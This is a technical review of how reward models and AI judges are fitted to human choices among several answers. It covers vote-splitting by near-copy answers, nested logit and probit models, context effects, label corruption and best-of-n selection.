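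The experiment confirms that the reversal can happen in a trained reward model, but it doesn't show how often it happens in practice. The researchers fixed the mix of answers and the mix of tastes. They report results for only one prompt, though they write that others gave similar results. Ziegler and colleagues also trained a softmax on the best of four samples from one policy, so their design was open to this problem, but that doesn't show it affected their scores.

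The paper's closing illustration seems to contain a slip. In it, a rater chooses the concise answer with probability 2/5 when there is one informative alternative, and this probability is said to rise to 2/3 under IIA when there are three. IIA implies that it would fall to 2/11, because the odds of choosing the concise answer over each informative one stay at 2 to 3. The figure of 2/3 is correct for a different calculation. If the concise answer still gets 2/5 of choices from the set of four, a softmax fitted to those choices predicts that it would win 2/3 of pairs. The slip doesn't affect the proofs or the experiment.

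### One case, four losses

Suppose raters see Short, Full and Reworded, the near-copy of Full. Full and Reworded suit 60% of raters, who rank both above Short, and the other 40% put Short first. Everyone orders the near-copies at random. The developer can use these labels in four ways:

- **Softmax on the top choice.** The shares are 30% for Full, 30% for Reworded and 40% for Short. Short's weight (the exponential of its score) is therefore 4/3 of Full's.
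- **Winner paired with each loser.** Full wins in 30% of sets and Short in 40%. When Reworded wins, the label doesn't show how Full compares with Short. The Bradley-Terry fit therefore also gives a ratio of 4/3.
- **Full ranking split into all pairs.** Raters who choose Reworded now also report that Full is better than Short. Full beats Short in 60% of rankings, so the ratio is 2/3.
- **Plackett-Luce on the full ranking.** The first choice favours Short, as before. But once a rater has picked one of the near-copies, the second choice is always the other near-copy, never Short. The best compromise between the two stages gives a ratio of 1/2.

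The next table shows how often each fit predicts Full will beat Short in a direct comparison. The last column shows the predictions after a second near-copy of Full is added to the set.

| Loss | Short's weight relative to Full | Full beats Short | With another near-copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-choice softmax | 4/3 | 43% | 33% |
| Winner paired with each loser | 4/3 | 43% | 33% |
| Full ranking, all pairs | 2/3 | 60% | 60% |
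| Full ranking, Plackett-Luce | 1/2 | 67% | 71% |
| Actual preferences | | 60% | 60% |

Only the losses that use full rankings get the order right. Xu and colleagues suggest that converting choices from larger sets into pairs might give more robust results, but warn that it may have other flaws. This example shows one flaw, which is that if raters record only the winner, converting to pairs gives the same wrong answer as the softmax because the comparisons that would have corrected it are missing.

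Plackett-Luce has the opposite bias from the top-choice losses, since it scores an answer higher when the answer has near-copies. If 45% of raters want Full or Reworded and 55% want Short, Plackett-Luce still scores Full slightly above Short. Full gets the higher score whenever more than 44.4% of raters want Full or Reworded, and adding a second near-copy lowers that threshold to 40.9%.

Splitting rankings into all pairs is exact when a single set of scores fits every pair. When tastes are too varied for that, the result can depend on which answers are in the pool, as with the Borda count. This method also assumes that raters order the losing answers with some care.

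### Grouping near-copies with nested logit

If the labels record only the winner, the developer can instead tell the model which answers resemble each other. Nested logit, a standard model in transport economics, puts similar options into groups and lets their random errors be correlated. The probability of choosing answer i from group g is

```
G(g) = sum over answers j in g of exp( s(j)/λ )

P(i) = [ G(g)^λ / sum over all groups h of G(h)^λ ]
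       × [ exp( s(i)/λ ) / G(g) ]
```

The first factor is the chance that the rater picks something from the group, and the second is the chance that the rater then picks answer i from that group. The parameter λ lies between 0 and 1, and at 1 the formula is an ordinary softmax. As λ approaches 0, a group of equally good near-copies attracts no more choices than one of them would alone.

In the example, Full and Reworded form one group and Short forms another. The formula then puts Short's weight at 2^λ × 2/3 of Full's, which ranges from 4/3 at λ = 1 to 2/3 at λ = 0. But every value of λ fits the observed shares of 30%, 30% and 40% perfectly, so these sets alone can't show which one is right. The developer also needs some direct comparisons of Full and Short:

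```
λ = log2( odds of the group against Short in the set of three
          / odds of Full against Short in the pair )
```

Both odds are 1.5 in the example, so λ is 0. The developer needs roughly 1,800 choices of each kind to estimate λ with a standard error of 0.1, if the choices are independent and the scores and λ are the same throughout.

Assuming that λ is 0 can do more harm than ignoring near-copies. In the next table, Full beats Short in 60% of pairs throughout, but the actual λ varies.

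| Actual λ | Full or Reworded wins in the set of three | Softmax estimate of Full against Short | Estimate with λ fixed at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 43% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 68% | 51% | 68% |
| 0.73 | 71% | 55% | 71% |
| 1 | 75% | 60% | 75% |

The third row comes from Chatbot Arena. In nested logit, the log-odds between two answers in the same group are (s(i) − s(j))/λ, so 1/λ corresponds to the multiplier k that Bakshi and colleagues estimated. Their k of 1.37 for versions of one model gives a λ of 0.73. At that value, the softmax underestimates Full's win rate by 5 points but still ranks the answers correctly, while treating the near-copies as a single answer overestimates it by 11 points. The Arena figure describes models rather than individual answers, so a developer shouldn't simply adopt it, but it suggests that the reversal in the four-loss example occurs only when answers are closer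 substitutes than two versions of a model.

Nested logit can also handle a near-copy with a mistake. If Full's near-copy recommends hot water, a small λ turns a modest score difference into a lopsided vote between the two, while both can still do fairly well against Short. The main practical difficulty is deciding which answers to group together. Answers may be similar in content but not in tone, and a simple nested logit puts each answer in only one group.

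### Learning which answers go together

A correlated probit model estimates how similar the answers are from raters' choices, so nobody has to define groups of similar answers. It assumes that each rater's values for the answers come from a multivariate normal distribution, with an average for each answer and a covariance for each pair. The covariance is positive when raters who like one answer tend to like the other.

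Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues proved in *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) that no number of choices between two answers can reveal these covariances. If three answers have the same average value, raters split 50-50 on every pair, whatever the correlations. But if Full and Reworded are correlated, raters who see all three choose Short more often. The shares below assume that all three values have the same variance and that Short is uncorrelated with the other two.

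| Correlation between Full and Reworded | Any pair | Short chosen from three |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 38% |
| 0.8 | 50% | 43% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |

The general theorem also covers unequal averages. For any correlated probit model with at least three answers, infinitely many others predict the same result for every pair.

Cherapanamjeri and colleagues also proved that choices from sets of three are enough to determine the averages and covariances, apart from an arbitrary zero point and scale. The proof uses the probability of each full order of three answers. A developer who records only winners can recover these probabilities by also collecting pairs:

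```
P(A, then B, then C) = P(B beats C in a pair) − P(B chosen from A, B, C)
```

If there are only three answers, the pairs are essential because top choices from one set of three provide only two independent shares, too few to estimate the model's four free parameters. A dataset that mixes sets of three with some pairs is therefore much more useful than one with only sets of three.

The number of rankings the method needs grows roughly with the square of the number of answers, and Cherapanamjeri and colleagues proved that no method can do much better. Their lower bound implies that, to estimate every covariance to within about 0.01 (on a scale where the average variance is 1) with 95% confidence, each pair of answers must appear together about 300 times. For 100 answers to one prompt, that is about half a million sets of three. Ordinary preference data contain far fewer, so a reward model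 would have to predict covariances from the text of the answers.

The researchers tested the model on sushi rankings and on ratings of jokes and films. They showed it how a person had ordered four items and asked it to predict that person's choice between two others. A probit trained on choices from sets of three was more accurate than one trained on pairs in all 16 settings. Compared with an ordinary logit, which ignores correlations, its median accuracy to two decimal places was higher in one setting, lower in one and equal in 14. The largest gain was on a sushi dataset, from 66% to 68%. The researchers call the improvement modest and attribute this to large differences in average popularity in these datasets. In synthetic data where all the averages were equal and only the correlations mattered, accuracy rose from 50% to 79% in one case.

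If the model is right, the answer with the higher average always wins a majority of direct comparisons, so these averages could serve as a reward that near-copies don't distort. However, two groups with opposite tastes don't form a normal distribution, so the model would only approximately describe the raters in the four-loss example.

### Ranked choice models

Tang and Feng (2025), in *Beyond Pairwise*, built a general method for training a chatbot directly on top choices or partial rankings. Any model that predicts choices from the answers' scores can supply the loss, provided it is practical to fit. They tried a softmax (with Plackett-Luce for rankings) and a model called Mallows-RMJ, in which only the order of the scores matters:

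```
P(answer chosen from K) = φ^d / (1 + φ + φ² + … + φ^(K−1))
```

Here d is the number of answers in the set that score higher than the given answer, and φ lies between 0 and 1. With φ = 0.5 and three answers, raters choose the best 4/7 of the time, the second 2/7 and the third 1/7, so the odds of the first over the third are 4 to 1. Removing the second answer lowers those odds to 2 to 1, so the model doesn't satisfy IIA.

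This doesn't help with near-copies, because both models treat two answers with the same scores the same way, whether or not the answers resemble each other. In the four-loss example, the exact Mallows-RMJ formula puts Short first whether it is fitted to top choices alone or to first and second choices. Relaxing IIA therefore isn't enough to prevent the reversal. The model also has to account for which answers are close substitutes.

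Tang and Feng trained Llama 3 8B on answers to UltraFeedback prompts, using labels from another reward model. The table shows win rates against reference answers on two benchmarks, with GPT-4.1 mini as the judge. The middle column corrects for answer length.

| Training method | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, corrected for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on pairs | 40.2% | 41.2% | 32.6% |
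| DPO on all pairs implied by the top two | 38.5% | 33.0% | 29.6% |
| Softmax, top choice | 48.1% | 41.3% | 35.6% |
| Plackett-Luce, top two | 47.7% | 40.1% | 35.8% |
| Mallows-RMJ on pairs | 48.7% | 39.3% | 36.5% |
| Mallows-RMJ, top choice | 51.2% | 39.2% | 36.3% |
| Mallows-RMJ, top two | 53.0% | 42.0% | 37.2% |

Mallows-RMJ with the top two improves on DPO by 13 points on AlpacaEval, but by less than one point after correction for length. Much of the gain may therefore come from longer answers. Mallows-RMJ achieves more than half of the 13-point gain using only pairs, so larger sets explain only part of the gain. Training took 2.3 hours with pairs and 3.5 hours with sets of five.

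Splitting rankings into all pairs did badly in Tang and Feng's experiment, although it was the most accurate loss in the four-loss example. The two results don't conflict, because Tang and Feng's labels all came from one reward model, so there were no raters with different tastes for the split to represent fairly. Their result shows that a method can treat near-copies correctly and still train a worse chatbot.

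### Modelling the influence of the set

None of these models can represent an attraction effect that raises an answer's own share of choices. They would need to let an answer's value depend on the other answers in the set. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepHalo*, do this with a neural network that divides the value of answer j in a set S into separate parts:

```
u(j in S) = v(j)
          + sum over each other answer k of v(j; k)
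          + sum over each pair of other answers k, l of v(j; k, l)
          + …
```

A softmax of these values then gives the choice probabilities. v(Full; Padded) is positive if Padded makes Full more attractive, and v(Full; Reworded) is negative if Reworded takes choices from Full. A compromise effect gives a positive v(Full; Short, Exhaustive), since Full is in the middle only when both Short and Exhaustive are present.

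The network first converts each option's features into a list of numbers. Each further layer averages information over the set and uses it to adjust every option's numbers. In the basic version, one layer captures the influence of single options, two layers add the influence of pairs, and so on, so the designer can limit how complicated the effects are by limiting the number of layers.

The evidence comes from travel and hotel choices. On a dataset of shopping trips in the San Francisco Bay Area, a version of DeepHalo limited to single options and pairs fitted almost as well as the full model, with an average loss of 1.534 against 1.533. On 275,609 hotel bookings, the test loss was 2.624 for a plain softmax, 2.576 for a neural network that ignores the rest of the set, and 2.526 for DeepHalo. About half of DeepHalo's improvement over the softmax therefore came from using each hotel's own features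 more flexibly. The rest came from accounting for the other hotels in the set, which raised the predicted probability of the chosen hotel by about 5% on average.

Even that 5% may not all be a context effect. A traveller who searches for cheap hotels sees mostly cheap hotels, so the set gives information about the traveller. A model can use this information even if no hotel changes how the traveller sees another. For a reward model, randomly assigning the third answer would remove this ambiguity.

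Zhang and colleagues ran the experiments on a single Google Colab T4 graphics processor, so computing power is less of an obstacle than getting varied data. To show that the model could recover known effects among four soft drinks, they simulated 2,000 choices from each of the 11 possible sets. With chatbot answers, the model would have to use different answers to different prompts to learn how features such as length influence one another.

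### Reproducing the effect or removing it

A reward model usually has to give each answer one score, even if its developer has fitted a model in which the value depends on the set. It may seem natural to use v(j), the part that doesn't mention other answers, and discard the rest. But Zhang and colleagues point out that choices don't determine these parts separately unless the developer adds further constraints. The log-odds between Full and Short in a pair are

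```
[ v(Full) + v(Full; Short) ] − [ v(Short) + v(Short; Full) ]
```

The developer can measure how much adding Padded to the pair changes the odds by comparing choices from the two sets. But no choice data can separate v(Full) from the effect of showing Short beside it. Removing context effects therefore means choosing a reference situation, such as a direct comparison without a third answer, and scoring every answer as if raters had seen it there.

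Even with a fixed reference, one score per answer may not fit the labels. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) studies this problem for pairwise choices by raters with different preferences. Its theorem divides a reward model's avoidable loss into two parts. The embedding loss arises when the model can't distinguish between two answers. The agreement cost arises when the model can distinguish between them, but no set of scores fits all the comparisons.

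Suppose Full beats its faulty hot-water version in 98% of comparisons, and Short wins half of its comparisons with each. A model that can't detect the temperature mistake gives all three answers the same score, so it predicts both comparisons with Short correctly but gives Full only a 50% chance of beating the faulty version. A model that detects the mistake scores Full 0.72 above Short and Short 0.72 above the faulty version. It predicts that Full beats the faulty version 81% of the time, closer to the actual 98%, but also that Full beats Short 67% of the time, when the actual rate is 50%.

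| Model | Embedding loss | Agreement cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses the water temperature | 0.198 | 0 | 0.198 |
| Detects the water temperature | 0 | 0.090 | 0.090 |

In experiments by Dong and colleagues with synthetic data and data on jokes and sushi, more detailed embeddings reduced the first part and increased the second, and the total was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. If a finer embedding keeps every distinction in a coarser one, it allows all the same scores and more, so the lowest achievable total can't rise. An intermediate optimum must then come from how the researchers restricted or fitted the scores, not from the detail itself.

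Their theory doesn't cover option-set effects, but the same reasoning applies to them. In the invented decoy example, Short and Full split 50-50 as a pair, but Full's relative share is 57% when Padded is present. A model that takes the whole set as input can represent both results. A model that gives each answer one fixed score has to predict the same share in both cases. With equal amounts of both kinds of data, that share would be about 54%. The training loss can't determine whether 50% or 57% is the true value, so the developer has to decide based on how people will use the answers.

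If a chatbot shows its users one answer, the reward shouldn't include the advantage Full gained from being shown with Padded, or any compromise effect created by Exhaustive, because users won't see those alternatives. When near-copies split the vote, the developer should correct the scores for the split.

There is more reason to reproduce the effects when the product itself shows several answers. Xu and colleagues give the example of a system that suggests replies to a customer-service agent, who picks one or writes another. If the aim is to predict which suggestion the agent will use, a model that ignores the other suggestions will predict worse.

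A third answer can also help raters judge the other two more accurately. For example, if it warns that hot water sets wine stains, raters may notice that one of the other answers recommends hot water. The odds between those two answers would then change, but using the choices made without the third answer would restore the raters' mistake. A developer should therefore read some of the sets with the largest shifts before treating the shifts as bias. If raters learned a relevant fact from the third answer, it is better to give that fact to everyone who judges the pair.

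### Choosing a loss

The developer should hold out some comparisons in which raters see only two answers, using the same prompts as the larger sets. The developer can use these to test which loss best predicts a choice between two answers, and none of the methods above can replace them.

1. Compare each kind of answer's share of the choices with its share of the answers shown. The kinds can be source models, lengths or groups of near-copies. If a kind wins most direct comparisons but gets less than its share of choices from larger sets, a softmax on top choices is likely to score it too low.
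2. With full rankings, start by splitting them into all pairs and averaging the loss within each prompt. Fit Plackett-Luce as well. If raters choose as Plackett-Luce assumes, the two fits should agree apart from sampling error, so a large difference is a warning sign. Near-copies are one possible cause.
3. With top choices only, use a softmax if near-copies are rare. If they are common, use nested logit and estimate λ from a mixture of pairs and larger sets. Don't expect an improvement from pairing the winner with each loser.
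4. Consider a correlated probit only if the same answers appear in many different sets, or if the model can predict their correlations reliably from the text.
5. Use a model such as DeepHalo if the developer assigned third answers at random and found clear shifts within prompts. To get one score per answer, compute the model's predicted log-odds against a fixed collection of reference answers, one pair at a time, and average them. The scores will then depend on the reference answers, so the developer should remove near-copies from the collection and keep it the same between training runs.

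## Best-of-n selection with reward models and judges

In best-of-n selection, a reward model or an AI judge picks the answer that the user will see. A reward model's scores carry over any distortion that option sets caused in its training labels, although adding a candidate can't change how the model orders the others. An AI judge that reads all n answers together may be affected by the mix of candidates, as some judges were when researchers changed the third option.

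### How often a small bonus decides the winner

Suppose raters often chose Full partly because it was shown with both a shorter and a longer answer. The reward model scores each answer separately, so it can't learn to favour the middle of a set, but it can learn that answers of about 240 words tend to win. In the invented wine stain numbers, among raters who chose either Full or Short, 50% chose Full when only those two were shown, and 61% did when Exhaustive was added. Training on equal amounts of data from the two sets would make Full's score about 0.2 too high.

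The developer now samples n answers to a new prompt. To calculate how much the extra 0.2 matters, assume the following:

- The samples are independent, and their true quality follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation (SD) of 1 on the log-odds scale of the scores.
- Half the samples are of middling length, and length is unrelated to quality.
- The reward model's only error is to add 0.2 to every answer of middling length.

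The bonus decides the winner when it lifts an answer of middling length above a better answer of another length. For a small bonus b and a share m of answers with middling length, the chance of this is approximately

```
b × m(1 − m) × E(n) / SD
```

where E(n) is the average of the highest of n draws from a standard normal distribution.

| n | E(n) | Bonus decides the winner | Winners of middling length | Bonus decides if the SD is 0.5 |
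|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 5% | 55% | 10% |
| 16 | 1.77 | 9% | 59% | 17% |
| 64 | 2.34 | 12% | 62% | 22% |

The bonus matters more at larger n because the best candidates are closer together. This depends on quality being normally distributed. If it followed a standard Gumbel distribution, which has a heavier upper tail, the gap between the best candidates wouldn't shrink as n grows, and the bonus would never decide more than about 5% of cases. The last column shows that the bonus also matters more when the samples are more alike.

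The bonus affects style more than quality. When it changes the winner, the new winner is on average only about 0.1 worse than the best candidate, so best-of-64 loses about 0.01 of its 2.3 gain in quality. But 62% of winners now have middling length, up from 50%. When candidates are equally good, even a tiny bonus always determines the winner. The benchmark *RewardBench 2* (2025) includes prompts with many equally good answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow."

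*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks all answers correctly is optimal for best-of-n, although it can do worse than a less accurate one in reinforcement learning.

### Whether tests reveal corrupted labels

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether raters or accuracy tests would expose bad labels. Fifty raters recruited through Prolific each chose between two AI answers for 20 prompts. On four of those prompts, the next page presented the rejected answer as the rater's choice and asked the rater to justify it. Raters noticed the swap in 18 of the 200 swapped trials (9%), and 39 of the 50 raters never noticed one.

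The result suggests that asking raters to explain their choices is a poor way to catch a software error that records the wrong answer. It doesn't mean that 91% of preference labels are wrong, because the raters had already made a real choice before the swap. In 69 trials, their justification described the answer they had originally picked, though they didn't object to the one on the screen. In 42 trials, they praised something in the swapped answer. The page showed only one answer, which made the swap harder to notice than on a form that keeps both visible.

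Wu then randomly flipped a share of the labels in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset and trained reward models on the altered data. The table gives results for the smaller of two models, which had 86 million parameters.

| Labels flipped | Fall in pairwise accuracy | Test pairs ordered differently from the clean model |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points | 11% |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 20% |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 44% |

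The average score gap between preferred and rejected answers was more sensitive to wrong labels. It halved when 16% of labels were wrong for the smaller model, and when 33% were wrong for the larger one, which had 2 billion parameters. But a smaller gap needn't change which answer wins. If 70% of raters prefer A to B and a fifth of the labels flip, 62% of the labels still favour A. The score gap falls from 0.85 to 0.49, but with enough data A still scores higher.

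For the best-of-n test, Wu sampled 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, used the corrupted models to pick the best answer to each, and scored those picks with the clean model. The benefit of selection shrank as corruption increased, from 0.335 points with the clean model to about zero when half the labels were wrong. The corrupted models' own scores for their picks kept rising with n, so best-of-n revealed the corruption only because a clean model was available for comparison. At 50% corruption, pairwise accuracy had also fallen to chance, so that case alone doesn't show that best-of-n is the more sensitive test.

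Systematic errors did more damage than random ones. Flipping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps changed the order of 40% of test pairs in the smaller model, while flipping the 30% with the largest gaps changed 23%. A compromise or attraction effect should also reverse mostly close choices, so random flipping probably understates the harm from these effects. But Wu didn't test option-set effects, and reversing every close pair is a much stronger distortion than a bonus of 0.2.

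### Training on many models, selecting from one

Preference datasets often pair answers from different models, while best-of-n usually chooses among samples from one model. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that the source of the rejected answers determines which distinctions a reward model can learn. A reward model that has learned to score answers by traits typical of their source can't distinguish candidates that way when one model writes them all.

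In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of image captions, a reward model learned to distinguish human writing from model writing. On a benchmark where models had written both answers, this distinction was negatively correlated with the correct label.

Landesberg measured how well AI judges select within a prompt, using a quantity called recovery:

```
recovery = (quality of the judge's picks − quality of random picks)
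           / (quality of the best possible picks − quality of random picks)
```

GPT-5 separately scored four candidates for each of 5,000 prompts, with the candidates drawn from three different model setups. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, but recovery was only 21%. Most of the correlation came from agreement about which prompts had good answers overall, and the correlation within prompts was 0.27. Adding a deliberately bad answer to each set raised the overall correlation to 0.82 and recovery to 67%, although GPT-5 was no better at separating the good candidates.

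In a pilot with fresh samples from a single model, the correlation was 0.70, but recovery was only 2.2%. The judge picked the best of four answers 27.4% of the time, compared with 25% for random picks. The pilot is the closest of these tests to ordinary best-of-n, and it suggests that selecting among one model's samples is much harder, but it had only 24 prompts and its reference scores came from another language model.

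Best-of-n accuracy can also look worse than it is when compared with pairwise accuracy. In *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of varied preferences, a leading reward model was right on 70% of pairs, but even the best model identified the best of four answers only about 49% of the time. Random picking would be right 50% of the time with two answers but only 25% with four. Under the softmax formula, an answer that beats each of three rivals 70% of the time would be chosen from all four only 44% of the time. The 49% figure therefore doesn't show that the models become less reliable with more candidates.

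If a developer trains only on samples from the deployed model, the two answers to a prompt may be very similar. Sun and colleagues found that training on such pairs often failed to produce a useful reward model, and that comparing answers to different prompts helped most in these cases. However, their labels came from another reward model, and people may find it hard to compare answers to unrelated questions, such as one about wine stains and one about boiled eggs. The developer can instead train on answers from a mixture of sources and reserve sets of n samples from the deployed model for testing.

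### A reward measured from rejection

Best-of-n returns an answer even when all n are bad. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, address this with labels from a form that has a reject-all option. They treat rejection as one more option in the softmax, with its score fixed at zero:

```
P(answer i chosen) = exp(R(i)) / [ 1 + exp(R(1)) + … + exp(R(K)) ]
P(all rejected)    = 1 / [ 1 + exp(R(1)) + … + exp(R(K)) ]
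```

R(i) is then the log-odds of choosing answer i over rejecting everything. A positive value means a rater who saw only this answer would accept it more often than not. The standard for acceptance can vary by prompt, since raters may demand more from a factual answer than from a poem.

Their selection method generates answers in small batches:

1. Generate 16 answers and score them.
2. If the highest score is above a threshold, return that answer and stop.
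3. Otherwise, generate 16 more and compare the best of all 32 with a second threshold.
4. If that also fails, return nothing, or pass the question to a person.

With a threshold of zero, the method saves time. To prevent bad answers from getting through, Rho and Lee raise the threshold with the number of samples N, because more samples give more chances for a bad answer to get a high score by mistake. They collect scores on prompts where the chatbot rarely writes anything acceptable. If F(r) is the share of those scores at or below r, the threshold τ satisfies

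```
F(τ)^N = F(0)
```

The best of N answers then passes as rarely as a single answer passes a threshold of zero. The thresholds in the experiment were 0.599 for 16 answers and 0.748 for 32.

Rho and Lee had a small language model continue film reviews and a sentiment classifier score each continuation from −1 to 1, with positive scores counting as acceptable. They simulated 10,000 training labels by adding random noise to the scores of two continuations and a reject option. With ordinary best-of-n, the reward model accepted 104 bad continuations with one sample and 210 with 32.

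| Method, up to 32 samples | Bad answers accepted | Acceptable answers rejected | Share of acceptable answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary best-of-32 | 210 | 74 | 95.4% |
| Two batches, threshold of zero | 225 | 73 | 95.4% |
| Two batches, raised thresholds | 63 | 548 | 65.7% |

(The full counts for each method add up to 2,000, although the paper describes 1,000 test prompts.)

Raising the thresholds cut false acceptances by 70% but also rejected about a third of the acceptable answers. That tradeoff may be worthwhile for medical questions but not for a chatbot that suggests film reviews. Batching alone didn't make selection safer. Two batches with a threshold of zero accepted slightly more bad answers than ordinary best-of-32, although they cut the average time from 7.98 to 6.16 seconds.

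The experiment can't show how consistently people would use a reject-all option, because the simulated raters followed the model's formula exactly. Real raters may depart from it when the answers are near-copies. Suppose half the raters would accept Full. If the set also contains Reworded, half the raters still reject both answers, and the others split evenly between the two. The formula then gives each answer a reward of −0.69, so a threshold of zero would reject an answer that half the raters find acceptable. Rho and Lee call IIA a tolerable approximation in their setting but recommend a richer model when answers are correlated.

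They also warn against rebalancing the labels. If raters reject everything in 40% of sets and the developer discards enough of those sets to reduce the share to 20%, every reward rises by 0.98. On the experiment's scale, that increase would make nearly every bad answer look acceptable.

### Separate scores, tournaments and judging all n at once

An AI judge can score each answer alone, compare the answers in pairs, or read them all at once. In a knockout tournament, each pairwise comparison eliminates one answer, so choosing among n answers takes n − 1 comparisons. The table shows the number of judge calls needed for 16 answers when the judge makes each pairwise comparison twice, once in each order.

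| Method | Judge calls | Answers read |
|---|---|---|
| Separate scores | 16 | 16 |
| All at once | 1 | 16 |
| Knockout | 30 | 60 |
| Every pair | 240 | 480 |

*Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) trains a judge to compare two answers. It finds the best answer with a knockout, and compares every pair when it needs a rating for each answer. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) uses a simpler procedure, which shuffles the answers, compares the first two, and then compares each winner with the next answer. Like a knockout, this takes n − 1 comparisons for n answers, but the best answer is less likely to survive, for example when it wins each comparison 80% of the time, independently of the others.

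| n | Best answer wins a knockout | Best answer wins when each winner meets the next in line |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 64% | 62% |
| 16 | 41% | 24% |
| 64 | 26% | 6% |

In a knockout tournament of 64 answers, the best answer has to win six comparisons to be selected. When each answer is instead compared in turn with the current winner, the best answer may have to win as many as 63 comparisons if it comes early in the order.

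Even when the judge sees only two answers at a time, the other candidates can affect which one wins the tournament. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the winner depends on the draw, meaning how the answers are paired. Guan and Du (2026), in *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*, found few such cycles. Their judges' preferences were consistent in 89 to 98% of triples, and changing the draw made little difference to the results.

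The table shows the percentage of correct selections for each method when choosing among eight answers per question written by GPT-5.2. GPT-5 mini was the judge in every method except the first, which used a separate reward model.

| Method | AIME (maths) | HMMT (maths) | Humanity's Last Exam | Legal chess moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate reward-model scores | 68.0 | 30.1 | 11.7 | 58.3 |
| Knockout, five general verdicts per match | 69.3 | 31.2 | 11.0 | 61.7 |
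| Separate approvals on five aspects | 78.0 | 36.6 | 12.7 | 62.0 |
| Knockout, verdicts on five aspects | 82.7 | 39.8 | 15.0 | 70.0 |

A general knockout performed about as well as separate scores. When Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the answers, the knockout did no better than the reward model on any of these four tasks. On the maths problems, asking about specific aspects, such as logical soundness, helped more than comparison did, and combining the two worked best. The combined method can use about four times as many input tokens as separate approvals. These tasks have right answers, so the results may not apply to a choice between Short and Full.

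In Landesberg's test on 7,000 pairs, pairwise judging achieved 61.2% recovery, against 21.1% for separate scores. But when the judge had to find the best of four within a fixed token budget, comparing every pair did worse than separate scoring. A developer therefore needs to test judging methods at the intended n and token budget. *Knockout LLM Assessment* (2025) used knockouts for a different purpose, marking exams and translations, and reports that they raised the correlation with experts' marks by 0.07 on average.

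Judging all n at once takes little compute, but it exposes the judge to every option-set effect, and 16 answers the length of Full come to 3,840 words. Near-copies cause less trouble here than in training. If the judge chooses only once, it hardly matters which of several similar detailed answers it picks, because the user gets a detailed answer either way. Near-copies matter more if the developer asks the judge several times and counts votes, since three votes split across three detailed answers lose to two votes for one short answer. Counting votes by group of near-copies avoids this. *Joint Consistency* (2026) also uses groups in its knockout, where only candidates with different final answers compete.

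### Ranking with a biased judge

More comparisons don't remove a judge's bias. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) studied top-k selection, the task of finding the best k answers in a pool. They built pools of 30 answers from true and false statements, with five fully correct answers in each pool. They padded some answers with confident phrases that added no content. Fifteen AI judges compared every pair in both orders.

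Ranking the answers with a standard Bradley-Terry fit recovered only 50% of the top five when Llama 3.1 8B was the judge and 56% with GPT-4o mini, because these judges favoured elaborate answers. With GPT-5.1, it recovered all five. Selecting a single answer was much easier because any of the top five answers counted. The top-ranked answer was fully correct 97% of the time, averaged over the five competent but biased judges. Selection would be harder in a best-of-n task with only one best answer.

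The researchers then added the bias to the Bradley-Terry model:

```
log-odds that a beats b = q(a) − q(b) + c × ( x(a) − x(b) ) + κ
```

Here q is quality, x is 1 for an elaborate answer and 0 for a plain one, c is the judge's bias towards elaboration, and κ is the advantage of coming first. Raising the quality of every elaborate answer by 0.5 and lowering c by 0.5 leaves all the predictions unchanged, so we can't tell from the comparisons whether elaborate answers are better or the judge merely likes them. Multiplying the number of comparisons by 26 didn't help. The position effect κ can be separated from quality because each pair appears in both orders.

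A developer can still estimate c by assuming that quality and elaboration are unrelated. The assumption held in the artificial pools, where the correction raised recovery of the top five to 82% for Llama and 76% for GPT-4o mini. On real summaries, where people tended to prefer longer ones, correcting for length lowered recovery from 52% to 43%.

The paper offers two remedies. One is to collect a few trusted comparisons and apply the correction only if the corrected ranking agrees with them at least as well as the uncorrected ranking does. With 10 or more trusted comparisons, this rule never allowed a harmful correction in the tests, although it often excluded useful ones. The other is to write a plain and an elaborate version of the same content and require the model to assign both the same quality. The judge's preference between the two versions then measures c directly.

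The same reasoning applies to the bonus for medium length. Comparisons among ordinary answers can't show whether 240-word answers are better or the judge just scores them higher for their length. Writing the same points at 60, 240 and 700 words would give a fairer test, as long as changing the length doesn't also change how useful the answer is.

### Turning n samples into new training pairs

Developers also use best-of-n to produce training data. They can take the highest-scoring answer as the preferred one and pair it with the lowest-scoring or a random answer. If the reward model's ranking also supplies the label, its errors enter the new data. The next table applies the earlier assumptions to 16 samples, with the same bonus of 0.2 for middling length.

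| Pair | Average gap in score | Middling answer preferred, when only one has middling length |
|---|---|---|
| Two random samples | 1.13 | 56% |
| Best and a random other | 1.88 | 59% |
| Best and worst | 3.53 | 67% |

Pairing the best response with the worst gives the clearest difference in quality, but it also makes length a better predictor of the label. A new model that learned both quality and length perfectly would give them the same relative weight as the old one did. But length is much easier to detect than quality, so a real model might rely more on length.

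The worst of 16 answers may also have an obvious fault, such as stopping in mid-sentence. A model trained on such pairs learns little about how to separate the best few candidates, which best-of-n requires. He and colleagues also found that chatbots trained less well on pairs with very wide gaps than on pairs with moderate gaps. Pairing two random samples avoids obvious contrasts, but many of these pairs will be too similar to be useful.

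Pairing the highest-scoring answer with a random other answer is a reasonable default, with some best-and-worst pairs to teach the model about serious faults. If people label the pairs, some should contain two high-scoring answers, because a small bonus in score decides the winner in those cases. The raters shouldn't see the scores.

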